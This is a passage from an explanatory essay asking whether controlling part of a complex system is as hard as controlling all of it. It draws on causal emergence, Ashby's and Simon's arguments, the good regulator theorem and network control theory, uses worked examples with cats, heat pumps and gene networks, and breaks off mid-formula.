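*X* is the detailed state, *Z* is the macro variable, and *I* measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. They prove that any macro variable that passes this prediction test also has a property they call causal closure, which means that every intervention that affects the variable's future can be made at the macro level, without checking the detailed state.

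This guarantee holds only if *X* includes everything relevant and an intervention doesn't alter the probabilities. It would fail if a third person sometimes opened the door. Rosas and colleagues also distinguish between closure that follows from the transition probabilities alone and a weaker kind that holds only for certain starting conditions. A controller needs the stronger kind, because an intervention may put the system into a state it never reaches by itself. For example, if everybody ate diets that raised HDL and LDL together, total cholesterol would predict heart disease as well as the two separate values do. Once a drug raised only one of them, the total would no longer predict as well.

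### Causal emergence

Setting a variable may achieve nothing even if the variable is closed. The colour of the cat's chair is closed, because the next chair is red half the time whatever colour the present one is. For the same reason, choosing the colour now has no effect on the colour a minute later.

Hoel's theory of causal emergence tries to measure this missing quality. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, give each description of a system a score made of two parts. Determinism is high when each state leads reliably to one next state. Degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same next state. For a description with *n* states,

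$$\text{determinism}=1-\frac{H(E\mid C)}{\log_2 n},\qquad \text{degeneracy}=1-\frac{H(E)}{\log_2 n},$$

and the score, which they call CP for "causal primitives", is determinism minus degeneracy. *C* is the present state, which an imagined experimenter sets to each possibility equally often, and *E* is the next state. *H* is uncertainty in bits. It is 0 when the outcome is certain, 1 for two equally likely outcomes and 2 for four.

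In the four-chair case, the cat has two equally likely moves from any chair, so *H*(*E* | *C*) is 1 bit. Since log<sub>2</sub> 4 is 2, determinism is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Over the whole experiment the cat lands on all four chairs equally often, so *H*(*E*) is 2 bits, degeneracy is 1 − 2/2 = 0, and the score is 0.5. The same steps give the other two rows.

| Description | States | *H*(*E* given *C*) | *H*(*E*) | Determinism | Degeneracy | CP |
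|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 4 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Room | 2 | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Describing the cat by its room raises the score by 0.5, and Hoel calls this kind of gain causal emergence. Most groupings of states are more like the colours. In a six-state system that Jansma and Hoel analyse, the full description scores 0.63, one arbitrary grouping scores 0.13, and a well-chosen one scores 0.84. Good groupings are hard to find because even eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways.

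Jansma and Hoel also design systems in which only one grouping of states adds to the score. They arrange states in a cycle, where each state passes to the next with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. Grouping part of the cycle simplifies nothing, but the whole cycle, treated as one state, always leads back to itself. They describe this as controlling emergence with "pinpoint precision". They control how the system is created, because they set every transition probability themselves, but this doesn't show that anyone could do the same to an existing brain or economy. Varley (2026), in *From description to design*, aims to automate the design of systems with desired emergent properties.

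### Objections to causal emergence

The first version of Hoel's theory relied on an imagined experiment that tries every state equally often, and several critics have objected to that experiment. Suppose the kitchen had nine chairs and the bedroom one. An experimenter who puts the cat on each chair equally often puts it in the kitchen 90% of the time, but one who chooses each room equally often puts it there 50% of the time. Comparing the two scores therefore partly means comparing two different experiments.

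Hoel replies that each scale should have its own experiment, just as people can test a light switch without counting its atoms. He also says the newer score can show a gain even when the macro experiment only summarizes the detailed one. The flat with two chairs in each room supports this second point, since the two experiments agree there and the gain is still 0.5. But the size of the gain can depend on how often the experimenter tries each state.

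The cat example also shows a problem with the score. Hoel's first version multiplied it by log<sub>2</sub> *n*, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1 bit for the chairs and 1 × 1 = 1 bit for the rooms, so it found no emergence. Hoel regards such cases as failures of the old measure. A sceptic could answer that both descriptions give the same one bit of information about the next state, and that the room description scores higher only because the new formula divides by a smaller maximum. The sceptic seems to be right about control, because a person who can choose the cat's chair can do everything that a person who can only choose its room can do. Someone using the macro description doesn't need to learn about the chairs, but she can't control anything more by using it.

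Reductionists ask how the whole can add anything if the parts already determine what happens. Hoel accepts that causal emergence disappears if every detailed state leads with certainty to its own unique next state. He replies that most scientific models are not like this, and that a model with no uncertainty would have to cover the whole universe, so nobody could intervene from outside it. This is a reasonable defence for a theory meant to help controllers, who always act on part of the world with incomplete knowledge.

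Hoel's theory also has practical limits. *Emergence* (2025), a review that spans physics, biology and computer science, notes that the theory applies to systems modelled as Markov chains, like the cat's table of moves, that someone must first choose how to group the states, and that the computations become hard for large systems. Jansma and Hoel have partly addressed these limits by searching the possible groupings automatically, but their largest networks had 40 states and they knew every probability in advance.

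Hoel in turn objects to using closure as a measure of emergence, because a closed variable may contribute nothing, as with the colour of the chairs. But a high score isn't enough for a controller either. Jansma and Hoel don't require their groupings to preserve the detailed dynamics, and report, without showing the data, that checking for this made no significant difference to their results. A grouping's score is an average over its members, which can hide an ambiguous manipulation just as a 61% risk of heart disease can hide one of 10% and one of 80%. A controller needs closure to know that it doesn't matter how she sets the variable, and a reliable effect to make setting it worthwhile.

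### How directly can someone set a property?

People can set a macro variable directly to the extent that its effects do not depend on how the parts realise it. One simple way to measure this is to take every available way of giving the variable a chosen value *y*, find the highest and lowest resulting chances of an effect *e*, and subtract:

$$D=\max_{x:\,\tau(x)=y}P\big(e\mid \mathrm{do}(x)\big)-\min_{x:\,\tau(x)=y}P\big(e\mid \mathrm{do}(x)\big).$$

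For a medium total cholesterol and heart disease, *D* is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 in the original example and zero in the altered one. It is also zero for the cat's room a minute later, and close to zero for the temperature of well-mixed air. Exact abstraction requires *D* to be zero for every effect in the simple model, but a controller can often tolerate a small error. Rubenstein and colleagues suggested relaxing their condition to allow such errors, and *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) studies the approximate case.

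When *D* is small, controlling a property takes less knowledge, but it still requires a way to change that property. For example, nobody can set the temperature of the Sun, even if the arrangement of its atoms matters very little.

When *D* is large, a controller can divide the variable or restrict how she sets it. The doctor can treat LDL and HDL as separate targets, as Rubenstein and colleagues recommend for reasoning about heart disease. Or she can keep to one drug whose effects she has tested, though the results apply only to that drug, not to other ways of reaching the same total cholesterol.

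## When do connections between parts make partial control as hard as total control?

A doctor can treat LDL and HDL as separate targets only if she can change one without upsetting the other. If every part of a system affected every other part, she couldn't do this, because correcting the second part would undo her work on the first. Systems this interconnected are the strongest case for meanderingmoose's claim that partial control is as hard as total control.

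### Ashby's waiting times

The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby (1952), in *Design for a Brain*, asked how a brain with ten billion nerve cells could learn anything in one lifetime. His model of learning was the homeostat, a machine with four units that all affected one another. When the units became unstable, the machine changed its own settings at random until all four were steady. Ashby concluded that a homeostat the size of a brain would take forever to find stable settings.

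To show why, he compared three ways in which *N* parts can settle, where each part has a chance *p* of settling in any given second. If all of them have to settle in the same second, the average wait in seconds is

$$T_1=\frac{1}{p^N}.$$

If the parts settle in turn, and each stays settled while the next one tries, the average wait is

$$T_2=\frac{N}{p}.$$

If all the parts try at once and each keeps its own success, the wait lasts until the slowest part settles. Ashby found this average difficult to specify and put it at roughly 1/*p*. The exact value comes from adding up, for every second *k*, the chance that at least one part is still unsettled:

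$$T_3=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\Big[1-\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)^N\Big].$$

Ashby's example has 1,000 parts and a *p* of 1/2. The last column below shows the average wait until one chosen part settles permanently.

| How the parts settle | All 1,000 parts | One chosen part |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same second | 2<sup>1000</sup> seconds, or about 3 × 10<sup>291</sup> centuries | the same |
| One after another | 2,000 seconds | 2 to 2,000 seconds, depending on its place in the queue |
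| In parallel, keeping each success | about 11 seconds | 2 seconds |

When all the parts have to settle together, the parts that are still changing disturb any part that settles early. The chosen part stays settled only once all 1,000 have settled, so controlling one part takes as long as controlling all of them. When the parts work in parallel, about half of the unsettled ones settle each second, which leaves about one unsettled after ten seconds.

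Ashby gives times of about 8 minutes and half a second for the two faster arrangements, but his own formulas give 33 minutes and 2 seconds. He seems to have multiplied by *p* where the formulas divide by it. The error doesn't affect his argument, because both sets of times are negligible beside 10<sup>291</sup> centuries.

These waiting times are for blind trial and error. Someone who knew how the parts affect one another could calculate the right settings without waiting. But if the parts can only settle together, she would have to know how all 1,000 behave, since any part she left out could unsettle the one she cares about. In a system like this, meanderingmoose is right that achieving even a partial goal requires the complete model.

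Ashby didn't think brains work this way. He cites an experiment by G. Parker, who fed a sea anemone on one side of its mouth, alternating meat with filter paper soaked in meat juice. After eight or ten trials the anemone took only the meat on that side. The other side still accepted both and had to learn separately.

Complete independence would also be a problem. When an animal chews, the same tongue movement may be safe while the teeth are parting and painful while they are closing, so no movement is right or wrong by itself. Emergent properties depend on interactions by definition, so a system of completely separate parts would be easy to control but would have no emergent properties. Ashby thought that connections in the brain come and go. A learner driver may steer towards the pavement when changing gear, while an experienced driver can change gear without affecting the steering.

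### The two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity*, by the economist Herbert Simon (1962), illustrates the value of keeping partial successes with the example of two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. When the telephone rings, a watchmaker has to put down whatever he is assembling, and it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go, so he loses all his work on it. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but when the phone rings he loses only the one he is working on.

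If the phone rings during one step in a hundred, Simon calculated, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computing course at MIT, corrects this to 1,973. If *p* is the chance of a call during each step, the expected number of steps needed to join *k* parts is

$$S_k=\frac{1}{p}\left(\frac{1}{(1-p)^k}-1\right).$$

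This comes to about 2.3 million steps for Tempus. Each of Hora's assemblies takes between 10 and 11 steps, so the whole watch takes about 1,174. Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If it rings during only one step in a thousand, the same formula gives 1,720 steps for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora, so Tempus takes about one and a half times as long.

A person must also be able to recognise a partial success to keep it. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, she needs only about 500, because she can find the settings one dial at a time. The dials stay where she leaves them in both cases, but without the clicks she can't tell which ones are set correctly.

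### Nearly decomposable systems

Most systems don't divide as neatly as Hora's watches. Simon calls a system nearly decomposable if the parts within each group interact strongly and the groups interact weakly. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, thick walls between rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. The temperatures below are made-up values for two rooms with two equal cubicles each.

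| | Room A, cubicle 1 | Room A, cubicle 2 | Room B, cubicle 1 | Room B, cubicle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 26°C | 14°C | 12°C | 8°C |
| Hours later | 20°C | 20°C | 10°C | 10°C |
| Days later | 15°C | 15°C | 15°C | 15°C |

The two rooms barely affect each other in the short run. Over longer periods, each room's temperature depends on the other's average temperature, but not on how heat is spread between the other's cubicles. Someone who wants room A at 20 degrees this afternoon can ignore room B, but to keep it there all week she needs a thermometer in room B, and only one. At most, she needs a detailed model of her own room and a summary of everything else.

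Simon concedes that nearly decomposable systems are very rare among all conceivable systems. He thinks they are common in nature because complex things evolve much faster when they can form from stable pieces. This explanation may not cover things that people design all at once, and Saltzer notes that the early operating system MS-DOS had almost no hierarchy. Saltzer also suggests that the weather is a large system that doesn't divide into nested groups.

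Social systems are another doubtful case. *Complex systems* (2011) points out that a business lobby may influence both a government's policies and a healthcare system's strategy, although it isn't contained in the state. Simon himself makes an exception for consumption, which is strongly linked to most other parts of an economy. Someone steering one industry may be able to ignore most of the others, but not what consumers do.

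### More connections, earlier dead ends

The biologist Stuart Kauffman devised the NK model to study systems whose parts are neither fully independent nor fully connected. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, an online notebook, lists *Design for a Brain* among the inspirations for Kauffman's book *The Origins of Order*. The model has *N* parts, each with two possible states. Each part adds a randomly assigned amount to a total score, and that amount depends on the part's own state and the states of *K* other parts. A simple search method changes one part at a time and keeps the change only if the score rises.

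When *K* is 0, each part has a better state regardless of the states of the others, so the improver can reach the best arrangement by correcting one part after another. When *K* is larger, changing a part also changes the contributions of the parts that depend on it, and the improver can get stuck short of the best arrangement. For example, suppose two switches score 5 when both are off, 3 or 4 when only one is on, and 9 when both are on. An improver who starts with both off lowers the score by turning on either switch, so she stays at 5.

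At the highest possible *K*, *N* − 1, changing any part redraws every part's contribution. An arrangement is a dead end if its score is higher than the scores of the *N* arrangements that differ from it by one part. Since all *N* + 1 scores are random, each arrangement has a 1/(*N* + 1) chance of being a dead end. Ten parts have 1,024 arrangements, of which about 93 are dead ends. With 1,000 parts, an improver who starts at random usually gets stuck after fewer than ten changes, whereas she would make about 500 improvements if *K* were 0.

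*K* also affects how much a person must know before she changes a part. If *K* is 2, changing one of 1,000 parts affects about three contributions on average, and she can check those and ignore the rest. If *K* is 999, it affects all 1,000. Even a *K* of 2 connects most of the parts indirectly, so she can change a thoroughly interconnected system without thinking about everything at each step. The contributions in the model are random, but someone who understands the connections in a real system may know which parts to change together, as when she turns on both switches in the example above.

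### Requisite variety

A controller also has to deal with disturbances from outside the system. The law of requisite variety, from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), sets a lower limit on how many different responses this requires.

Suppose someone wants to keep a whirlpool at a constant width while the stream's flow varies, and she can choose between two rocks. The widths in this table are invented.

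| Flow | Small rock | Large rock |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 cm | 3 cm |
| Medium | 3 cm | 4 cm |
| High | 4 cm | 5 cm |
| Very high | 5 cm | 6 cm |

She can get 3 cm at low flow with the large rock and at medium flow with the small one, but neither rock gives 3 cm at the two higher flows. The best she can do is to limit the whirlpool to two widths, 3 cm and 5 cm. In general, if any single response gives a different outcome for every disturbance, then

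$$\text{number of outcomes}\;\ge\;\frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}.$$

With four flows and one acceptable width, she needs at least four rocks. If any width from 3 to 5 cm is acceptable, two rocks are enough.

Dense connections make this requirement harder to meet because they let more disturbances reach the property being controlled. In a system with ten independent disturbances that can each be on or off, holding the chosen property constant takes 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 responses if every combination affects it differently. If only two disturbances reach the property, four responses are enough, however much the other eight affect the rest of the system. The law therefore makes partial control as demanding as total control only when everything that disturbs the system also disturbs the chosen property in its own way.

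### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Requisite variety concerns how many responses a controller has. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, made a claim about what a controller must know to choose between them. They argued that, under very broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be isomorphic with the system, meaning that their structures match. If this meant that every controller needs a full working model, it would support meanderingmoose's claim.

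The proof establishes much less. It counts a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimising the outcome's entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that Jansma and Hoel use. Suppose a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another when the system is in the same state. It could make outcomes more predictable by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. A best regulator therefore produces one outcome for each state, and the simplest way to do this is to have one response for each state. If *S* is the system's state and *R* is the response, this means

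$$R=f(S).$$

For the whirlpool, *f* could be a list of which rock to use at each flow. The list corresponds to the stream in that each flow has an entry, but it contains nothing about how water moves. The theorem also doesn't guarantee the desired width, since a whirlpool that is always 6 cm wide is as predictable as one that is always 3 cm wide.

johnswentworth (2023), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, explains that such a regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose a response, but it needn't work out the state internally. Other people have doubts about the original paper too. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* puts its citations at over 1,700 and notes that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims. The mathematician John Baez questioned this in a blog post, which a passage in *Fixing the Good Regulator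 Theorem* cites.

johnswentworth repairs the theorem by changing the regulator's task. The regulator receives information about the system and must store a summary of it before learning which goal to pursue. If the possible goals are varied enough, any summary that omits something relevant to the system's state will fail for some of them, so the best regulator has to store a model. Someone who will only ever want a 3 cm whirlpool can manage with a list of rocks. Someone who might later want any combination of width, speed and depth needs to know much more about the stream. A complete model is therefore a reasonable requirement for open-ended control but not for a single fixed goal.

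### How much does feedback need to know?

The list of rocks works only if someone can measure the flow. With feedback, she can measure the width instead, and she can often learn by trial which way to correct it. Ashby gives the example of students using a microscope, which reverses movement. If an object appears too far to the right, the student has to push the slide further right to centre it. Students are clumsy at first, but after a few days they coordinate their movements well, without having to learn optics.

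In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved what they called the internal model principle, which in its original form applies to linear systems. If a feedback controller removes the error caused by a persistent disturbance, and still does so when the system's own properties change slightly, the controller must include a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

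This copy can be very simple. Suppose a car on a long hill needs 3 extra units of throttle to stay at its target speed. If its cruise control adds one unit for every km/h that the car falls short, the car settles about 3 km/h too slow, because at the target speed it would get no extra throttle at all. The cruise control can remove this error by adding it up over time:

$$\frac{du}{dt}=k\,(v_{\text{target}}-v).$$

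Here *u* is the throttle, *v* is the speed, and *k* sets how strongly the controller reacts. The throttle keeps rising until the car reaches its target speed and then stays at whatever level the hill requires. The running total is the internal model of the hill's constant pull, because a total stays constant when nothing is added to it. If the road rose and fell in regular waves, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

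The principle requires a model of the disturbance, not of the car. To choose *k*, the engineer needs to know roughly how strongly and quickly the car responds, since too large a *k* could make the speed swing up and down. But she doesn't need to model every part of the engine.

### When the rest of the system pushes back

Feedback on one quantity can fail if connections carry the correction elsewhere and the rest of the system reacts. Imagine *n* neighbours who share a water pipe and each want 1 litre a minute. Opening a tap far enough to supply 1 litre if no other tap were open takes *a* litres from each of the other neighbours. If only one neighbour adjusts her tap, she can easily get her litre, and the others get a little less.

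If all the neighbours adjust their taps, each has to make up for everyone else's corrections. Each tap then has to be open far enough to supply, by itself,

$$u=\frac{1}{1-(n-1)a}\ \text{litres a minute.}$$

Suppose *a* is 0.01. With ten neighbours, *u* is only about 1.1. With a hundred neighbours it is 100, and with 101 no setting gives everybody a litre, so they would all keep opening their taps further. The connection between any two neighbours is equally weak in all three cases, but each neighbour has more connections in the larger groups. If a hundred neighbours shared ten separate pipes, with ten people on each, *u* would be about 1.1 again.

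On the crowded pipe, one neighbour can't secure her own litre just by watching her own flow. She has to limit what the others do, or find out how they will respond and stay ahead of them, so even her partial goal requires her to deal with the whole pipe.

### When the claim holds

Partial control is as hard as total control when three conditions hold together:

- **Dense coupling.** Nearly every part affects the chosen property enough to matter, either directly or through other parts.
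- **No separable modules.** The controller can't treat some of the parts as a group and replace the rest with a summary, such as the average temperature of the next room.
- **No kept partial success.** Progress on one part disappears when other parts change, or the controller can't recognise it.

These conditions cover the knowledge and search that control requires, but not how many inputs or how much energy it takes. meanderingmoose's argument relies only on all aspects of a whirlpool's behaviour being interconnected, which isn't enough to make partial control as hard as total control. The cubicles in Simon's building are all interconnected too, yet someone can control the temperature of one room for an afternoon without knowing anything about the others. A whirlpool may well have dense coupling, but a person who finds a rock that gives 3 cm at one flow can record which rock it was and use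 it whenever that flow returns, so she keeps this success while she looks for the right rock for the next flow.

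## What does control theory say about steering only part of a network?

Engineers can calculate how much easier partial control is than total control when the parts of a network influence one another in simple proportion. The linear model of such a network has two equations:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt}=\mathbf{A}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{B}\mathbf{u},\qquad \mathbf{y}=\mathbf{C}\mathbf{x}.$$

The first equation is Li and Liu's model of a network with state **x**, links **A** and inputs **u** that act through **B**. In the second, which is for partial control, **y** lists the properties the controller cares about, and each row of **C** defines one of them as a weighted sum of the parts. A row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere picks out one part, while a row with 1/1,000 in each of 1,000 places gives the average of 1,000 parts. The theory therefore covers some macro variables, such as an average temperature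 or total cholesterol, but not a whirlpool's diameter, which is not a weighted sum of the positions and speeds of the water.

### The rank tests

Suppose a heat pump serves a bedroom and a study. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> be the pump's output, which is negative when it cools, and let *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> be how many degrees warmer the bedroom and the study are than the air outside. The input *u* is how fast the controller turns the output up or down. At first, assume that the rooms lose no heat, and that each unit of output warms the bedroom by 2 degrees an hour and the study by 3. Then

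$$\mathbf{A}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\2&0&0\\3&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf{B}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The engineer Rudolf Kalman devised a test for whether total control is possible. For a network of *n* parts, one writes **B**, **AB**, **A**²**B** and so on up to **A**<sup>*n*−1</sup>**B** side by side. **B** shows what the input reaches directly, **AB** what it reaches through one link, and **A**²**B** what it reaches through two. Total control is possible exactly when

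$$\operatorname{rank}\,(\mathbf{B},\ \mathbf{AB},\ \dots,\ \mathbf{A}^{n-1}\mathbf{B})=n,$$

where the rank is the number of rows that remain after one discards any that are combinations of the others. For the heat pump the matrix is

$$(\mathbf{B},\ \mathbf{AB},\ \mathbf{A}^2\mathbf{B})=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&2&0\\0&3&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The third row is 1.5 times the second, so the rank is only 2. The study therefore always warms 1.5 times as much as the bedroom, however the pump is run.

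To test for partial control, one multiplies the controllability matrix by **C** and checks that the rank of the product equals the number of targets. *On the Popov-Belevitch-Hautus tests for functional observability and output controllability* (2024) dates this version of the test to 1960.

| Target | **C** times the matrix | Rank | Rank needed | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedroom | (0, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 | yes |
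| Average of the two rooms | (0, 2.5, 0) | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Bedroom and study separately | (0, 2, 0) and (0, 3, 0) | 1 | 2 | no |

A property can therefore be controllable in a network that nobody can control as a whole.

Real rooms lose heat. Suppose the bedroom loses 1 degree an hour for every degree that it is warmer than outside, and the study loses 2. The matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&2&-2\\0&3&-6\end{pmatrix},$$

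which has rank 3, so one pump can now bring both rooms to any pair of temperatures. The controller can do this by timing. If she heats both rooms and then cools them until the study is back where it started, the bedroom will still be warmer, because it holds its heat longer. If both rooms lost heat at the same rate, the rank would drop back to 2.

### Effort

The rank tests show whether control is possible but not how much effort it takes. As before, effort is half the total of the squared inputs over time. Here it measures how sharply the controller turns the pump up and down, not her electricity bill. The least effort that brings the targets to their chosen values at time *T* is

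$$E_{\min}=\tfrac12\,\mathbf{d}^{\mathsf T}\left(\mathbf{C}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{C}^{\mathsf T}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{d},\qquad \mathbf{W}=\int_0^T e^{\mathbf{A}s}\,\mathbf{B}\mathbf{B}^{\mathsf T}e^{\mathbf{A}^{\mathsf T}s}\,ds.$$

Here **d** lists how far each target must move from where it would end up if left alone, and **W** measures how easily the inputs can move the parts, separately and together, in the time available. This table applies the formula to the rooms that lose heat, with the pump initially off and both rooms at the outside temperature.

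| What must be true after one hour | Least effort |
|---|---|
| The rooms' average temperature is up 2 degrees | 2.6 |
| The bedroom is up 2 degrees | 3.0 |
| The bedroom is up 2 degrees and the study is unchanged | 537 |
| The same, and the pump's output is back to zero | 1,026 |

Warming the bedroom takes little effort, but the method that takes the least also warms the study by about 2.3 degrees. Preventing this takes about 180 times as much effort, because the two rooms respond so similarly that the controller has to heat and cool them strongly to warm only the bedroom.

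Dropping a target can never increase the least effort, since any input that works for the full list also works for a shorter one. Klickstein, Shirin and Sorrentino (2016), in *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks*, asked how much it saves. In a small network of three nodes, as network researchers call the parts, a particular change took 382 units of energy when all three nodes had targets and 66.3 when only one did. For larger networks they studied the worst case, meaning the most expensive change of a given size. If *p* of a network's *n* nodes are targets, the average worst case follows

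$$\log E_{\max}\approx \eta\,\frac{p}{n}+\text{constant},$$

where *η* depends on the network. The energy therefore falls exponentially as the number of targets falls. If cutting the targets from 100% of the nodes to 70% saves a factor of a thousand, cutting them to 40% saves another factor of a thousand.

Klickstein and colleagues found this pattern in artificial networks and in maps of real ones, including food webs, power grids and metabolic networks, though they assigned the strengths of the links at random. Targeting fewer nodes saved the most energy in sparse networks where a few nodes have most of the links, which also take the most energy to control in full. Which of two networks needs more energy can depend on how many nodes are targets. For example, one electronic circuit needed more energy than one metabolic network when every node was a target, but less when fewer than 60% were.

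The energy needed to control part of a network depends on which nodes are targeted as well as how many. *Energy cost for target control of complex networks* reports that the energy required can differ by several orders of magnitude between target sets of the same size, and extends the calculation to networks that are not fully controllable. Chen and Yong (2019), in *Optimizing target nodes selection for the control energy of directed complex networks*, found that the target sets requiring the least energy lie close to the nodes that receive the inputs.

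Partial control usually takes far less effort than total control, but this comparison exaggerates the practical benefit when total control was never a realistic option. Ordinary computer arithmetic breaks down on networks that are barely controllable, so Klickstein and colleagues had to use special software that kept calculation errors below one part in 10<sup>100</sup>, which is more precise than any pump or drug dose.

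### The number of inputs

*Controllability of complex networks* (Liu, Slotine and Barabási, 2011) shows how to find the smallest number of inputs needed for total control, using only a map of which nodes affect which. The method is to choose as many links as possible without any two sharing a starting node or an ending node. Each node that no chosen link points to needs its own input. In the insulated house, the pump has a link to each room, but only one of these links can be chosen because both start at the pump. The pump and the other room therefore need separate inputs.

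By this method, total control of gene regulatory networks, which show how genes switch one another on and off, requires separate inputs to about 80% of the nodes. The four maps that Liu and colleagues used ranged from 75% to 97%. More connections reduced the requirement. In large random networks the share of nodes that need inputs is roughly

$$n_D\approx e^{-k/2},$$

where *k* is the average number of links at a node, counting both directions. With ten links per node, fewer than 1% of the nodes need inputs. Dense connections therefore make total control easier in this respect, because an input can use them to reach other parts.

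Controlling a network with fewer inputs can take more energy, because each input has to act through a longer chain of nodes. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* found that the energy needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain, and that adding a few inputs at well-chosen places along the longest chains greatly reduced it.

The figure of 80% also depends on an assumption about each node. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2013), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, pointed out that in Liu and colleagues' model a node keeps its value unless another node or an input changes it, as a perfectly insulated room does. Real genes, animals and nerve cells don't behave this way. Proteins, for example, break down, and each type does so at its own rate. One can draw a tendency like this as a link from the node to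 itself. If every node has such a link, one can choose all of these self-links at once, because no two start or end at the same node. A single input signal is then enough to control the network for nearly any strengths of the links. Similarly, the heat pump could control both rooms once they lost heat at different rates.

Cowan and colleagues called it unreasonable to conclude that one input is enough to control a cell in practice, and they used that conclusion to argue that this kind of test is a poor guide to real networks. They wrote that it is more useful to ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable, as the two rooms are when one must warm and the other must not. They conceded that ignoring a node's own tendencies may be reasonable if the controller acts much faster than those tendencies do.

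They also pointed out that bringing a system to a state is different from keeping it there. To hold several properties at chosen values, a controller needs at least one independent input for each property. When one pump heats both rooms at a steady output of *c* units, the bedroom settles at 2*c* degrees and the study at 1.5*c*. The pump can bring the rooms to any two temperatures for a moment, but it can hold them only in the ratio 4 to 3. Holding fewer properties requires fewer inputs, so partial control is again easier.

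### Reprogramming cells

Müller and Schuppert (2011) raised another objection to the 80% figure in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*. They noted that experimenters had turned connective-tissue cells into stem cells, nerve cells and heart muscle cells by raising the activity of between one and five of the roughly 30,000 genes in mammalian cells. Müller and Schuppert suggested that so few are enough because genes act in large coordinated groups, and because five to fifteen overall patterns of activity describe most of the differences between cell types.

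In their published reply, Liu and colleagues agreed that reprogramming takes fewer inputs, but said it is not total control. They described a cell type as an attractor, a state that a system returns to by itself after a small disturbance. To reprogram a cell, an experimenter moves it from one attractor to another, without trying to set each gene to an arbitrary level. They added that their maps were very incomplete. If the real networks have ten times as many links, their formula reduces 80% to 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

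Experimenters had already changed one cell type into another, even though Liu and colleagues thought that maps of gene regulation probably covered less than 10% of the possible links. This seems to count against meanderingmoose's claim that steering needs a complete model.

Feedback vertex set control steers a whole network by controlling only some of its nodes. Bernold Fiedler, Atsushi Mochizuki and their colleagues developed the method, and Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016) extended it and applied it to real networks in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*. A feedback vertex set is a group of nodes that includes at least one node from every feedback loop. Forcing these nodes to behave as they do in a desired attractor makes the rest of the network approach that attractor.

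For example, suppose genes P and Q switch each other off. The pair has two attractors: P on with Q off, or Q on with P off. The two genes form a single loop, so P alone is a feedback vertex set. If an experimenter holds P on, Q goes off, and any genes that depend on P and Q change to match. When she stops holding P on, the cell stays in its new state, because Q is no longer active enough to switch P off.

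In a larger network, if a node in every loop is held, no loop can sustain another state. Each remaining node settles according to the nodes upstream of it. The proof requires each node's value to decay rather than grow without limit, but otherwise it holds for any equations. The experimenter must know which nodes affect which, and how the held nodes behave in the attractor she wants. She must also fix any node that affects others but is not itself affected by any, such as a signal from outside the cell.

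Zañudo and colleagues found that this method requires controlling between 1% and 18% of the nodes in gene regulatory networks, whereas Liu and colleagues' method for total control requires 75% to 96%. Some social networks showed the opposite. Employees in a company influence one another through many short loops, so moving between attractors required controlling most of the nodes, while total control required very few.

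They also tested two models of how genes divide a fruit fly embryo into segments. Without using the equations, their method had to control 52 nodes in one model and 14 in the other. It steered both to the normal pattern from a starting state that would otherwise have produced no pattern. When they used the equations, controlling 16 and 12 nodes was enough.

This method only reaches states that the system can maintain by itself. It could turn one cell type into another but couldn't, in general, set a single gene to an arbitrary level. Similarly, it couldn't produce a particular 3 cm whirlpool if the stream has no such attractor.

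### Knowledge

Klickstein and colleagues' formula for the cheapest input seems to support meanderingmoose's claim about knowledge:

$$\mathbf{u}^*(t)=\mathbf{B}^{\mathsf T}e^{\mathbf{A}^{\mathsf T}(T-t)}\,\mathbf{C}^{\mathsf T}\left(\mathbf{C}\mathbf{W}\mathbf{C}^{\mathsf T}\right)^{-1}\mathbf{d}.$$

With one target, **C** has a single row, but **A** still appears in full, both in the exponential and inside **W**. The gap **d** also depends on the starting state of the whole network. Calculating the lowest-energy input from the equations therefore requires the same model of the network for one target as for a thousand.

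Some of that model may cancel out. In the house, the study doesn't affect the bedroom, so the study's numbers drop out of the formula when the bedroom is the only target. They would stay in if heat passed between the rooms, and in a densely connected network almost nothing cancels. Dense connections also made partial control so slow in Ashby's calculation of waiting times.

Even then, the controller can do without **A**. With one input and one target, let *h*(*s*) be how far the target has moved *s* hours after a brief push of one unit. In the notation above, *h*(*s*) = **C***e*<sup>**A***s*</sup>**B**, and the formula becomes

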